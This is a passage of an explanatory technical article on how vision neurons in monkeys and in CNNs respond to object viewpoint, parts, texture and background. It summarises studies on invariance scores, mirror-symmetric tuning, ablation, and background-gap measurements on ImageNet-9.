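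A group of narrowly tuned cells can still support recognition from every side. If six cells with this tuning width have preferred views 60 degrees apart, their summed response varies by only about 4 per cent around the circle. For the five objects used most in training, the recordings included several cells tuned to different views of the same object. Consistent answers from the monkey, or consistent labels from a classifier, are therefore poor evidence that any single neuron responds the same way across views.

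In-plane rotation also changed the responses of eight of the 11 cells tested, and only one cell's response stayed the same. The monkeys at first had trouble recognizing objects rotated in-plane, but they improved over a few sessions without being told whether they were right. Their recognition of objects rotated in depth hardly changed over as many as 15 sessions.

The study used two animals, each trained for hundreds of thousands of trials, so it cannot show how common such cells are in ordinary vision. The tuning seems to depend on learning. Of the 58 cells that responded only to blobs, 39 came from the monkey with more training on blobs, and the researchers found no selective responses to views that a monkey consistently failed to recognise.

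### Scores for selectivity and invariance

A network has too many neurons to inspect every curve by eye. Madan, Henry and colleagues reduced each neuron's behaviour to two numbers in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2020; journal version 2022), a year before the CMA-Search study.

They start with a grid for each neuron. Row $i$ is a category, column $j$ is a viewpoint, and the entry $a_{ij}$ is the neuron's average activation on pictures of that combination. They rescale the grid so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. The row with the largest sum is the neuron's preferred category, $i^*$. With $N$ categories and $N$ viewpoints, the average activation for the preferred category and for all the others is

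$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_{i^*j} , \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq i^*} \sum_j a_{ij} .$$

The selectivity score for category and the invariance score for viewpoint are

$$S_c = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}} , \qquad I_v = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right) .$$

The selectivity for category, $S_c$, and the invariance to viewpoint, $I_v$, both lie between 0 and 1. Swapping rows and columns gives the selectivity for viewpoint, $S_v$, and the invariance to category, $I_c$. A neuron is a category neuron if $S_c$ is greater than $S_v$, and a viewpoint neuron otherwise. The specialization score of a category neuron is $\sqrt{S_c I_v}$, which is high only if the neuron is selective for category and invariant to viewpoint.

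Here are invented grids for two neurons.

| Neuron and category | Front | Three-quarter | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bicycle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A, bus | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A, chair | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B, bicycle | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B, bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B, chair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

For neuron A, the bicycle average is 0.9 and the average of the other six entries is 0.1, so $S_c = 0.8/1.0 = 0.8$. Its bicycle activations range from 0.8 to 1.0, which gives $I_v = 0.8$ and a specialization score of 0.8. For neuron B, the averages are 0.6 and 0.067, and $S_c$ is again 0.8. But its bicycle activations range from 0.1 to 1.0, so $I_v$ is 0.1 and its specialization score is only 0.28. The two neurons are equally selective for bicycles, but neuron B responds only weakly when a bicycle faces the camera.

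The invariance score depends only on the highest and lowest entries in a row. A neuron that responds equally to 35 views and not at all to the 36th would score close to 0, and so would a neuron that responds to a single view, but their tuning curves would look different.

### Training on more combinations of category and view

The scores were part of an experiment on generalisation. Madan and colleagues tested whether a network can recognise an object from a direction missing from its training images, for example a car from the side when the training set showed that model only from the front and another model only from the side. They used several image sets. The most realistic was Biased-Cars, a set of rendered street scenes with five car models at angles between front and side, grouped into five bins of 18 degrees. They also used six categories and six viewing directions from iLab-2M, a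 set of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

For the cars, the grid has 25 combinations of model and view. The researchers held out five for testing, one from each row and column. They trained networks from scratch on different numbers of the remaining combinations, always with the same total number of pictures. With 3,400 training pictures of cars, going from 10 to 20 combinations reduces the pictures per combination from 340 to 170. The networks had to classify both the category and the viewpoint.

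Training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the unseen ones, even though the networks had fewer pictures of each. Accuracy on new pictures of the trained combinations fell somewhat. Accuracy on the unseen combinations also rose in a control experiment where each added combination was further away in angle than the last. This suggests that the improvement did not come just from training views that happened to lie closer to the test views.

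The likely reason is that adding combinations of category and view makes view a less reliable clue to category. If each training car appears from only one side, and that side is different for every car, a network can name them all by recognising the view alone.

The other comparison was between shared and separate networks. A shared network uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks, and only its final layers differ. In the separate design, one network learns the category and another learns the viewpoint. The shared networks did as well or slightly better on trained combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones, with all five CNN designs tested. Networks that split partway, whether earlier or later, gave results in between.

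Separate networks generalised much better than a widened shared network with eight times as many neurons, so the number of neurons does not explain their advantage. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to keep information about both tasks in the same neurons, while each separate network can discard what its task does not need.

The neuron scores fit this account. In the last convolutional layer, the typical specialization score rose as the training set covered more combinations, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. The difference was mostly in invariance and less in selectivity. In shared networks, about half the neurons became category neurons and about half became viewpoint neurons.

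The scores are averages over groups of pictures. Madan and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational. A network trained on more varied data may generalise better because its neurons are more invariant, or something else it has learned may cause both the invariance and the better generalisation.

### Which new orientations a network recognises

A related experiment measured accuracy separately at every orientation. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, such as 50 different aeroplanes. During training, between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation, and the others appeared only in a narrow band. In a typical band, the object could turn fully around one axis but only about 6 and 14 degrees either way around the other two.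 The networks then had to identify the others in all their remaining orientations, where guessing would give 2 per cent accuracy.

The researchers used pictures of aeroplanes, cars and the angular block figures from psychologists' mental rotation tests, with 200,000 pictures in each training set. They tested ResNet-18, another feed-forward CNN, a brain-inspired network with feedback and a vision transformer. All four learned to recognise the objects almost perfectly in the orientations used for training.

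In new orientations, the networks were most accurate close to the trained band. Accuracy was also above chance for in-plane rotations of trained views, and sometimes for views with a matching silhouette, such as an aeroplane seen from behind when the networks had been trained on it from the front. In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance.

To test this description, Cooper and colleagues turned it into a formula. Any two orientations differ by a single rotation through some angle $\phi$ about some axis $e$. For a new orientation, let $\phi_s$ and $e_s$ describe the rotation from trained orientation $s$, and let $c$ be the direction of the camera's line of sight. Closeness to training and similarity to an in-plane rotation are then

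$$A = \max_s \left(1 - \frac{\phi_s}{180^\circ}\right) , \qquad E = \max_s \left| c \cdot e_s \right| .$$

If training included only one orientation and the picture was then turned upside down, $A$ would be 0 and $E$ would be 1. Two more terms apply the same measures to matching silhouettes. The researchers passed each term through an S-shaped function, added the results and fitted the function's settings to the measured accuracy. Predicted and measured accuracy correlated above 0.8 in every main condition. This shows that the pattern is regular, although the fit used the same accuracies that it then predicted.

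Adding more objects that were seen in every orientation during training improved accuracy mainly for in-plane rotations, even when those objects were aeroplanes and the objects seen in only some orientations were block figures. Siddiqui and colleagues had found no such advantage for in-plane rotation with paperclips, but none of their paperclips appeared in every orientation during training.

Training on ImageNet first did not meaningfully change the pattern of failures. Randomly rotating the training pictures produced high accuracy for in-plane rotation, where the networks already had some success. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the other orientations may be hard because objects hide parts of themselves. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Siddiqui and colleagues' networks failed on new axes of rotation with bent wires, which hide very little of themselves.

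The training set may explain why accuracy sometimes fell below chance. During training, only the fully seen objects appeared in the untrained orientations. A network could learn that an aeroplane in such an orientation must be one of those objects, and this rule would always give the wrong answer in the test.

The neurons showed a similar pattern. Cooper and colleagues took each neuron in the layer before the output and compared its average activation for an object in the trained band, $p$, with its average in a set of new orientations, $q$:

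$$\delta = 1 - \left| \frac{q - p}{q + p} \right| .$$

A neuron with activations of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.8. Unlike Madan and colleagues' invariance score, this score does not depend on the variation within each set of orientations.

Invariance was higher for the orientations in which the networks could recognise partly seen objects, and it rose with accuracy. It was also closely related to invariance for fully seen objects in the same orientations. The proposed explanation is that neurons respond to features that different objects share. If a neuron has learned to respond to one aeroplane's tail in many orientations, it will respond to a similar tail on another aeroplane without learning it again.

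The network's overall score includes only neurons that are strongly active in both sets of orientations. This avoids counting inactive neurons as invariant, since two activations near 0 can give a high $\delta$. But it also excludes neurons that respond strongly in the trained band and are inactive elsewhere, which are the clearest cases of viewpoint sensitivity. The score therefore probably understates the loss of invariance in the hard orientations.

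### Mirror-symmetric tuning

Some neurons have tuning curves with two peaks. Five of the 61 view-tuned cells in the monkey recordings responded most to two views of a wire, 180 degrees apart, that looked like mirror images. In one face-processing area of the macaque brain, many cells respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to a front view. This partial invariance is called mirror-symmetric tuning.

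In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) looked for mirror-symmetric tuning in AlexNet and other networks. They rendered 225 objects in nine categories, each from nine views between left and right profile. For each layer, they measured how much the activations differed between each pair of views and put the results in a 9 × 9 table. They flipped the table left to right and correlated it with the original. The correlation is high if the layer's activations differ between views but are similar for mirror-image views.

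For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first layer after them. For cars and boats, it was already high in the network's first layer, because their front and back halves are roughly alike. For fruits and flowers, which have no clear left and right halves, it was low throughout.

The proposed cause has two steps. First, an object with matching left and right halves gives mirror-image pictures when it turns by the same angle to either side. A network that learns to give both pictures the same label tends to develop features that are equivariant to reflection. If $g$ is a left-right flip and $f$ is the convolutional part of the network, then

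$$f(g(x)) \approx g(f(x)) .$$

Second, later neurons combine activations from across the picture, and an average does not depend on where each activation lies. If $h$ is such an average, then

$$h(f(g(x))) \approx h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x)) .$$

Suppose a nose detector gives activations of 0, 0 and 6 across a picture of a face looking right, and 6, 0 and 0 across a picture of a face looking left. Both sets average 2, so a neuron that receives only the average responds equally to the two pictures.

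Farzmahdi and colleagues tested the two steps separately. When they replaced the first layer after the convolutions with a plain average, mirror-symmetric tuning remained about as strong, so the layer's learned weights were not needed. To test the role of training, they trained networks on photographs of house numbers. Networks trained on ordinary digits, most of which are not symmetric, developed little mirror-symmetric tuning for faces. They then flipped half the digits. The network developed the tuning if a flipped 7 was still labeled as a 7, but not if the flipped digits were labeled as ten new classes. The pictures were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the labels the network had to learn.

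This is strong evidence about how the tuning arises in CNNs. The vision transformer in the comparison did not show the tuning, which fits the explanation, but transformers also differ from CNNs in ways other than how they combine information across locations.

The researchers also masked parts of the pictures to find out what the mirror-tuned neurons responded to. In the two main examples, the tuning stayed largely the same when they kept only the quarter of the pixels that contributed most, and disappeared when they greyed out those pixels. When they cut the important regions into patches and shuffled them, the tuning mostly remained across the object set. These neurons therefore seem to respond to the presence of local features, such as a car's wheel, more than to their arrangement.

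### Curve detectors and dog heads

The average explains how a network can lose the difference between left and right, but the connections between neurons can show more precisely how it combines views. *Zoom In* traces these connections in two examples from InceptionV1.

The simpler one is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph that strongly activated one detector, that detector's activation gradually fell and the next one's rose. The family as a whole therefore responds at every angle even though each detector has a peaked tuning curve, much as the view-tuned cells in monkeys could.

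A curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. It has positive weights for small curves that run along the larger curve and negative weights for those in the opposite orientation. The detector for the next orientation has a rotated version of this pattern. This makes the family of detectors approximately equivariant to in-plane rotation, even though a CNN's design does not provide this property.

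The other example has two mirrored pathways for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Over three layers, each pathway builds its own detectors, including some that respond to a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. The pathways also have negative connections to each other, so a left-facing head lowers the activation of the right-facing detectors. Both pathways then feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

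In the dog circuit, the network detects the arrangement of features separately for each direction before combining the two. But in Farzmahdi and colleagues' experiment with shuffled pictures, the arrangement mattered little. Either way, the resulting neurons respond equally to left and right, so a tuning curve alone cannot show which mechanism a network uses.

The curve detectors handle rotation within the image plane, and the dog circuit combines two mirror-image views. Neither solves the harder problem of out-of-plane rotation in general, so recognizing a dog from above, for example, would need further detectors.

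### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A tuning curve measured with one object can also mislead us about what a neuron detects. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. If an experimenter recorded this neuron only while a camera circled a car, the activation would probably peak when the camera faced the car's front, and the neuron would seem to be tuned to one view of cars.

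Selectivity scores do not identify these neurons either. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.9 for cats, 0.9 for cars and 0 for two other categories. Its selectivity is $(0.9 - 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5$. A neuron with an average of 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for each of the other three categories gets the same score, although it has only one strong preference.

Polysemantic neurons probably exist because they let a network represent more features than it has neurons. InceptionV1, for example, has a clear car detector in one layer, then spreads the car information over several neurons in the next, most of which mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* calls this superposition. It causes little confusion as long as the features rarely appear together, but it means that the response to a car from a given view may be spread over many neurons, none of which looks important by itself.

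### Does a tuned neuron drive the prediction?

A neuron's activation can track an object around an orbit without affecting the label, as the invented wheel neuron's does. The standard test of whether a neuron affects the label is ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero or to its average and runs the rest of the network as before. Ablating the wheel neuron lowers the scores for "bicycle" and "unicycle" by the same amount, so the label stays the same at every angle. Ablating the frame neuron changes the label from "bicycle" to "unicycle" at 0 and 45 degrees.

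None of these studies reports removing view-tuned neurons and measuring the effect on predictions across an orbit. *Zoom In* announces a test of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but leaves the result to a later article. In Cooper and colleagues' paper, "ablation" means changing the training or leaving terms out of the formula that predicts accuracy.

Some of their other results are evidence against a simple link between invariance and accuracy. For the fully seen objects, which the training set had shown in every orientation, the networks were almost perfectly accurate throughout, even though the neurons were much less invariant in some orientations than in others. The output layer could presumably combine neurons tuned to different views, much as the monkey's brain may do. Invariance seems to matter more when a network has to generalize to a view it has not seen.

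Other interventions give good causal evidence about what activates neurons, but not about how much those neurons contribute to the final label. For example, pictures optimised to activate a curve detector contain curves, and curve detectors with hand-set weights behave much like the learned ones. Farzmahdi and colleagues' masking experiment has the same limit, because it measured how pixels affect neurons.

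The closest result to an ablation comes from Madan and colleagues, who removed a whole operation from ResNet-18, the pooling step at the end. They used pictures of handwritten digits in nine positions, with some combinations of digit and position missing from training. Without pooling, accuracy at naming digits in the missing combinations fell to the baseline. That network therefore needed pooling to generalise to new positions, but the result does not identify individual neurons, and a shift in position is much simpler than a rotation in depth.

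In monkeys, damage to the inferior temporal cortex severely impairs object recognition but leaves basic vision mostly intact. This shows that recognition depends on the area, but not that it depends on the 61 view-tuned cells in particular.

An ablation test of viewpoint would need to compare how removing a neuron affects accuracy at different viewing angles. If the classifier relies on a neuron tuned to the side view of a bicycle to assign the label, removing that neuron should reduce accuracy mostly for side views, and by more than removing a random neuron with similar activity. If accuracy falls equally at every angle, the neuron's tuning curve is a poor guide to how the classifier uses it.

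A test that removes one neuron at a time could still miss important neurons. Suppose two frame neurons each add 1.0 to the lead of "bicycle" over "unicycle", and the constant subtracts 0.5, leaving a lead of 1.5. Removing either neuron reduces the lead to 0.5 and keeps the label the same, but removing both reduces it to −0.5 and changes the label. Neurons with similar tuning curves therefore need to be removed together as well as separately.

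## How far recognition rests on parts such as wheels

The hypothetical wheel neuron in the previous section responded to a bicycle from every side but had no effect on the choice between "bicycle" and "unicycle". The claim that a classifier recognises objects by their parts can therefore mean several things, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
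| The network contains a detector for the part | Compare where a neuron is active with where the part is (network dissection) | Whether the label depends on that neuron |
| The label depends on the part | Hide the part, or switch off its detector | Whether the part would be enough by itself |
| The part alone is enough | Classify from small patches | Whether ordinary networks work this way |

### The car detector in InceptionV1

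One neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. According to *Zoom In*, it combines window features in the upper part of the area it covers with wheel features in the lower part. Its activation therefore depends on where these parts are as well as on whether they are present. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the essay, lists the car body as a third input.

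We can use this arrangement to predict how the neuron should respond to an upside-down car. Suppose the filter and the car are each two rows high, and the filter has a weight of 1 for windows in its upper row and 1 for wheels in its lower row. As the filter slides across the picture, it overlaps the car in three vertical positions.

| Position of the filter | Activation, upright car | Activation, car on its roof |
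|---|---|---|
| One row above the car | 0 | 1 (wheels in the lower row) |
| Level with the car | 2 | 0 |
| One row below the car | 0 | 1 (windows in the upper row) |

The peak activation halves when the car turns over. If the neuron has a constant of −1, so that one part in the right place is not enough to activate it, the upright car gives 1 and the overturned car gives 0. The curve detectors have negative weights for curves in the opposite orientation. Similar weights for parts in the wrong row would not change the table, because the neuron's output cannot go below zero. They would matter if the car body also added some activation, because they would cancel that activation.

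This assumes that the wheel and window detectors still work when the car is upside down. A wheel looks much the same either way up, but a car window usually narrows towards the roof, so the window detector may respond less.

A view from directly below should reduce the activation further, because the windows are hidden and the wheels appear edge-on, as dark strips instead of circles.

These are predictions about one neuron, not test results. The label could stay the same even if the predictions are right, because other neurons also contribute to it.

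### Finding part detectors

Network dissection is a way to search for part detectors without inspecting every neuron by eye. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes its use on VGG-16, a CNN trained on scenes. The program marks the areas of each picture where a neuron's activation is in its top 1 per cent. A separate segmentation model marks the areas that show a given concept, such as a wheel. The match score is the intersection over union of the two sets of pixels. If the program marks 100 pixels for a neuron and the segmentation model marks 120 for wheels, with 80 in both sets, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. The program names the neuron after a concept that it matches well.

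In the later layers of VGG-16, the method found neurons that respond consistently to aeroplanes, heads and fur. A network that generates pictures of scenes had a higher proportion of neurons for parts, such as the tops of chairs.

A good match is still only a correlation. If every wheel in the test pictures stands on a dark road, the method would also give the name "wheel" to a neuron that responds to anything round above a dark strip. It also can't find concepts that the segmentation model can't label.

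Ablation can show whether a label depends on a particular neuron. Ablating one "snow" neuron lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent, so the network used the neuron but could usually recognise a ski resort without it.

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The studies of tuning curves lacked this kind of link between a neuron's preferred view and errors on that view.

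### Which surfaces are in view when the classifier is right

Hiding one part of an object is harder than switching off a neuron, because turning the camera changes the view of many parts at once. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) built a program that can help by rendering 3D models in chosen poses and settings, running a classifier on the pictures and recording its predictions. They used it to test an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on renders of 3D models from 16 classes.

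The researchers also checked the renders against real photographs. For each of several physical objects, they chose five renders that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then recreated the scenes in a room and photographed them. In 85 per cent of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Chance would give about 50 per cent agreement, so the renders are a fairly good guide to the network's errors on real objects.

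The program can also record which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. For a surface point $s$, Leclerc and colleagues calculated

$$A(s) = \frac{\text{correctly classified renders that show } s}{\text{all renders that show } s}$$

and coloured the 3D model accordingly. On the coffee mug, accuracy was high when the bottom rim was visible and lower when the inside was.

All of these renders showed complete objects, so the colours do not show that the rim helps recognition or that the inside hurts it. When the inside of a mug is visible, the camera is looking down on it, which also changes the mug's outline. Leclerc and colleagues treat such maps as a source of hypotheses.

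Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so an empty mug seen from above might lack something the network relies on. To test this, researchers rendered a mug filled with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee from viewpoints that showed the inside. At each viewpoint, only the liquid varied. The label stayed the same for every mixture at just 20.7 per cent of the viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. More water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

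This is good evidence that the contents affect the label, but this mug's label was unusually easy to change. Even in simple poses on a white background, the network recognised the 3D model only 13.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for ImageNet photographs of mugs. When several classes have nearly equal scores, a small change in the image can change which one scores highest. The same liquid might have little effect on a mug that the network recognised confidently.

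### Aircraft parts and a sparse autoencoder

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for part detectors and ran both tests of dependence, blurring the picture and switching features off. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN further trained on 70 families of aircraft. It reached 92.2 per cent accuracy on new photographs.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Sharma looked for features that combine many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list in which most entries are close to zero. Here $x$ holds the 768 activations at one location of the classifier's last 7 × 7 grid, and $z$ holds 8,192 features:

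$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\text{mean squared error}(\hat{x}, x) + 0.01 \times \text{mean}(|z|) .$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of $x$, and the second keeps the features small, so that few are active at once. The reconstruction preserved 99.78 per cent of the variance in the activations.

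For each of the strongest features, Sharma then looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most, and picked eight features that seemed to show recognisable structures. Blurring the patch itself rarely changed the label, but blurring a 3 × 3 block of patches around it, up to 18 per cent of the picture, changed it more often. The table gives the share of the 50 cases in which the label changed, next to the result of blurring a random block of the same kind.

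| Main content of the top patches | Chosen block | Random block |
|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | 54% | 6% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 38% | 10% |
| Rear landing gear strut, Dash 8 | 24% | 2% |
| Wing and engine area, Boeing 747 | 22% | 2% |
| Windows of business jets | 16% | 6% |
| Windows of airliners | 12% | 6% |
| Struts between biplane wings | 6% | 2% |
| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 4% | 2% |
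| **Average** | **22.0%** | **4.5%** |

The averages show that the chosen areas matter more than random ones, but not that the named parts are responsible. A 3 × 3 block around the landing gear also covers some of the fuselage or an engine, and a random block may fall on sky or runway. Blurring a different part of the same aircraft would be a stricter control.

A network can use an area of the image even if blurring that area rarely changes the label. Blurring the Boeing 737's landing gear area lowered the score of the right class by 4.3, close to the average of 4.5 for all eight features. The label usually stayed the same, presumably because the score for "Boeing 737" had been well above the others before the blurring.

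By contrast, switching off one feature (setting it to zero at all 49 locations) lowered the score of the right class by 0.098 on average and changed no labels. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many features and locations. Blurring an area weakens all the evidence there, whereas switching off one feature leaves the others in place. Removing groups of related features would test this explanation.

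The names in the table are also uncertain. The Boeing 737 feature sometimes responded to engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. It may detect landing gear or that part of a Boeing 737, and the patches alone are not enough to tell which. The 50 strongest responses also give little information about what activates a feature weakly. A researcher would have to render the same aircraft from many sides, with and without its gear, to find out whether the feature still responds to landing gear as the view changes.

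### Patches, texture and shape

To test whether parts are enough without their arrangement, a researcher can build a classifier that has no access to the arrangement. It scores $P$ small patches separately and averages the results:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_i g_k(x_i) ,$$

where $g_k(x_i)$ is the score of patch $x_i$ for class $k$. Shuffling the patches leaves $z_k$ unchanged. The formula resembles the average over locations in an ordinary CNN, but there each location's features also contain information from the surrounding picture.

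Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, described in their 2019 paper *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, follow this design. If such a model names a picture correctly, local evidence was enough for that picture. The evidence need not be a part of the object, since a patch of road can also favour "car". The result shows that an ordinary CNN could often classify pictures correctly without using the arrangement of local features, but not that it does so.

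A patch classifier would not necessarily recognise an overturned bus, because turning the bus over also turns the contents of every patch. A patch with an upside-down window may be as unfamiliar to the classifier as the whole overturned bus.

The car detector's weights distinguish wheels below windows from windows below wheels, which is evidence against the view that networks detect only texture or local structure. *Zoom In* notes that many people have drawn that conclusion from work, including the BagNet paper, suggesting that networks rely mainly on those features. But one neuron cannot show how much the final label depends on arrangement.

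The best-known evidence that image classifiers rely on texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019). As Leclerc and colleagues describe it, the experiment used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. CNNs trained on ImageNet typically named the object that supplied the texture, while people typically named the one that supplied the shape.

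Leclerc and colleagues applied the same idea to 3D models, covering objects such as a teapot and a hammer with seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile. Among pictures that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95 per cent. The drop alone is weak evidence that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape, because a zebra-striped hammer is strange anyway. The labels are better evidence, since they usually fitted the animal skin better than the object's shape.

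A test that puts two cues in conflict only shows which one is stronger. Suppose a cat's outline adds 5 to the score for "cat" and elephant skin adds 6 to the score for "elephant". The network classifies the image as "elephant", although the outline might have been enough for "cat" if the skin had been plain grey. To measure how much a network depends on each cue, an experimenter would have to weaken one cue at a time without adding a conflicting one.

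A bias toward texture should make some rotated objects easier to recognize, because the pattern on a surface often changes less than the outline when an object turns. This fits the low error rates Alcorn and colleagues found for footballs with a black and white pattern. The bias does not help much with a vehicle, because its underside has different textures from its doors and windows.

### A mountain bike labelled as a unicycle

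In tests by Abbas and Deny, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 labelled a mountain bike "unicycle" or "tricycle" in some unusual poses. They turned each object in steps of 36 degrees about the roll and pitch axes, which produced 100 pictures per object. The model probably gave the label "unicycle" because one wheel was hidden behind the other.

The geometry makes this unlikely for most of the pictures. Suppose the wheel hubs are one metre apart, the wheels are 0.7 metres across and the tyres are 0.05 metres thick. A line of sight that passes through both wheels has to cross the 0.3-metre gap between them while moving sideways by no more than the thickness of a tyre. Its angle $\varphi$ to the plane of the wheels must therefore satisfy

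$$\tan \varphi \le \frac{0.05}{0.3} ,$$

which means at most about 9.5 degrees. If the bicycle starts in side view, pitch leaves this angle unchanged, and the nearest that 36-degree steps of roll can bring it is 18 degrees. Ignoring perspective, neither wheel would then cover the other in any of the 100 pictures. If the bicycle started at a slant, some of the pictures could be close to end-on, and "unicycle" would be an understandable answer for those.

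A missing wheel also cannot explain the label "tricycle", which would require an extra wheel. The hammerhead shark is a clearer example of errors linked to a missing part. The same network classified it as a tiger shark in poses where the hammer was invisible or barely visible.

This leaves two explanations for most of the bicycle errors: the parts are in an unfamiliar arrangement, or the parts themselves look different. When the line of sight is 18 degrees from the plane of the wheels, each wheel appears as an ellipse less than a third as wide as it is long, and a wheel detector may not respond to it. Distorted wheels seem the more likely cause because this network handled in-plane rotation well, and in-plane rotation moves the wheels but keeps them round. The comparison is indirect because the in-plane results cover all 17 objects, not just the bicycle.

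Editing an ordinary side view of a bicycle would distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter could erase one wheel, squeeze both wheels into ellipses, or turn the whole bicycle upside down, which leaves the wheels round. If the classifier labelled the image "unicycle" only when the wheels were squeezed, the problem would be in recognising wheels, and training a wheel detector on more angles might fix it.

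## How much of the answer comes from the background

A classifier can use evidence from outside the object as well as from the object's parts. In the best-controlled test, replacing a fitting background with a random one lowers accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the network and its training. Accuracy can fall further in photographs from unfamiliar places, but these usually also differ in lighting, distance and camera.

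### Networks trained without objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained AlexNet separately on objects and on backgrounds. ImageNet supplies bounding boxes, rectangles drawn around the object, for about 545,000 of its training photographs. For the object set, they cropped each of these photographs to its box. For the background set, they painted the box black and trained only on pictures that were at least half background. The table gives top-1 accuracy among 1,000 classes.

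| Trained on | Tested on original photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The network trained on backgrounds named the missing object in 14.41 per cent of pictures, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The ordinary network named it in 3.83 per cent of the same pictures. The higher figure measures how much a network can learn from backgrounds alone, and the lower one is closer to how much it learns from them in normal training.

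Both figures depend on more than the background. A black rectangle reveals the object's size and proportions, and the ordinary network's training photographs contained nothing like it. The 3.83 per cent is also not directly comparable with the 13.3 per cent that Bersch and colleagues found for newer networks, because their pictures had scenery in place of the rectangle.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks with people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. Volunteers saw 256 pictures and spent about two minutes on each. They named the object correctly in 18.36 per cent of the background pictures, compared with 41.65 per cent for the network trained on backgrounds. People did better on the cropped objects, with 81.25 per cent correct against 75.32 per cent. The background comparison favours the network because it had trained on 289,031 photographs with the object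 blacked out, while the volunteers knew only the list of classes.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test that recombines objects and backgrounds. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, merges 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each of the nine has 450 test pictures, so random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

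The researchers cut out each object with GrabCut, a segmentation program, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. To make an empty background, they covered the object's bounding box with copies of the largest strip of scenery beside it. They avoided inpainting programs, which might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They then pasted each cut-out onto an empty background from another picture.

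The table gives results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained only on the nine classes, using all the ImageNet photographs in them, and the other trained as usual on all 1,000 classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background alone | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object alone, on black | 84.1% | not given |
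| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Xiao and colleagues define the background gap (BG-gap) as the difference between the last two rows:

$$\text{BG-gap} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}} .$$

The difference in accuracy is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points for the network trained on nine classes, or about 580 of the 4,050 test pictures, and 6.0 points for the other network.

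Using the original photographs as the baseline would have given a larger loss, 96.3 − 75.6 = 20.7 points. But 6.4 of those points are lost even when a dog is pasted onto another dog's background. Traces of pasting and the loss of the exact original scene could both contribute to this smaller drop. These effects largely cancel in the BG-gap, so it isolates the class information in the background fairly well.

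The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. If the random draw includes the object's own class, one background in nine still fits. Accuracy $x$ on the other eight then satisfies

$$75.6 = \tfrac{1}{9}(89.9) + \tfrac{8}{9}x ,$$

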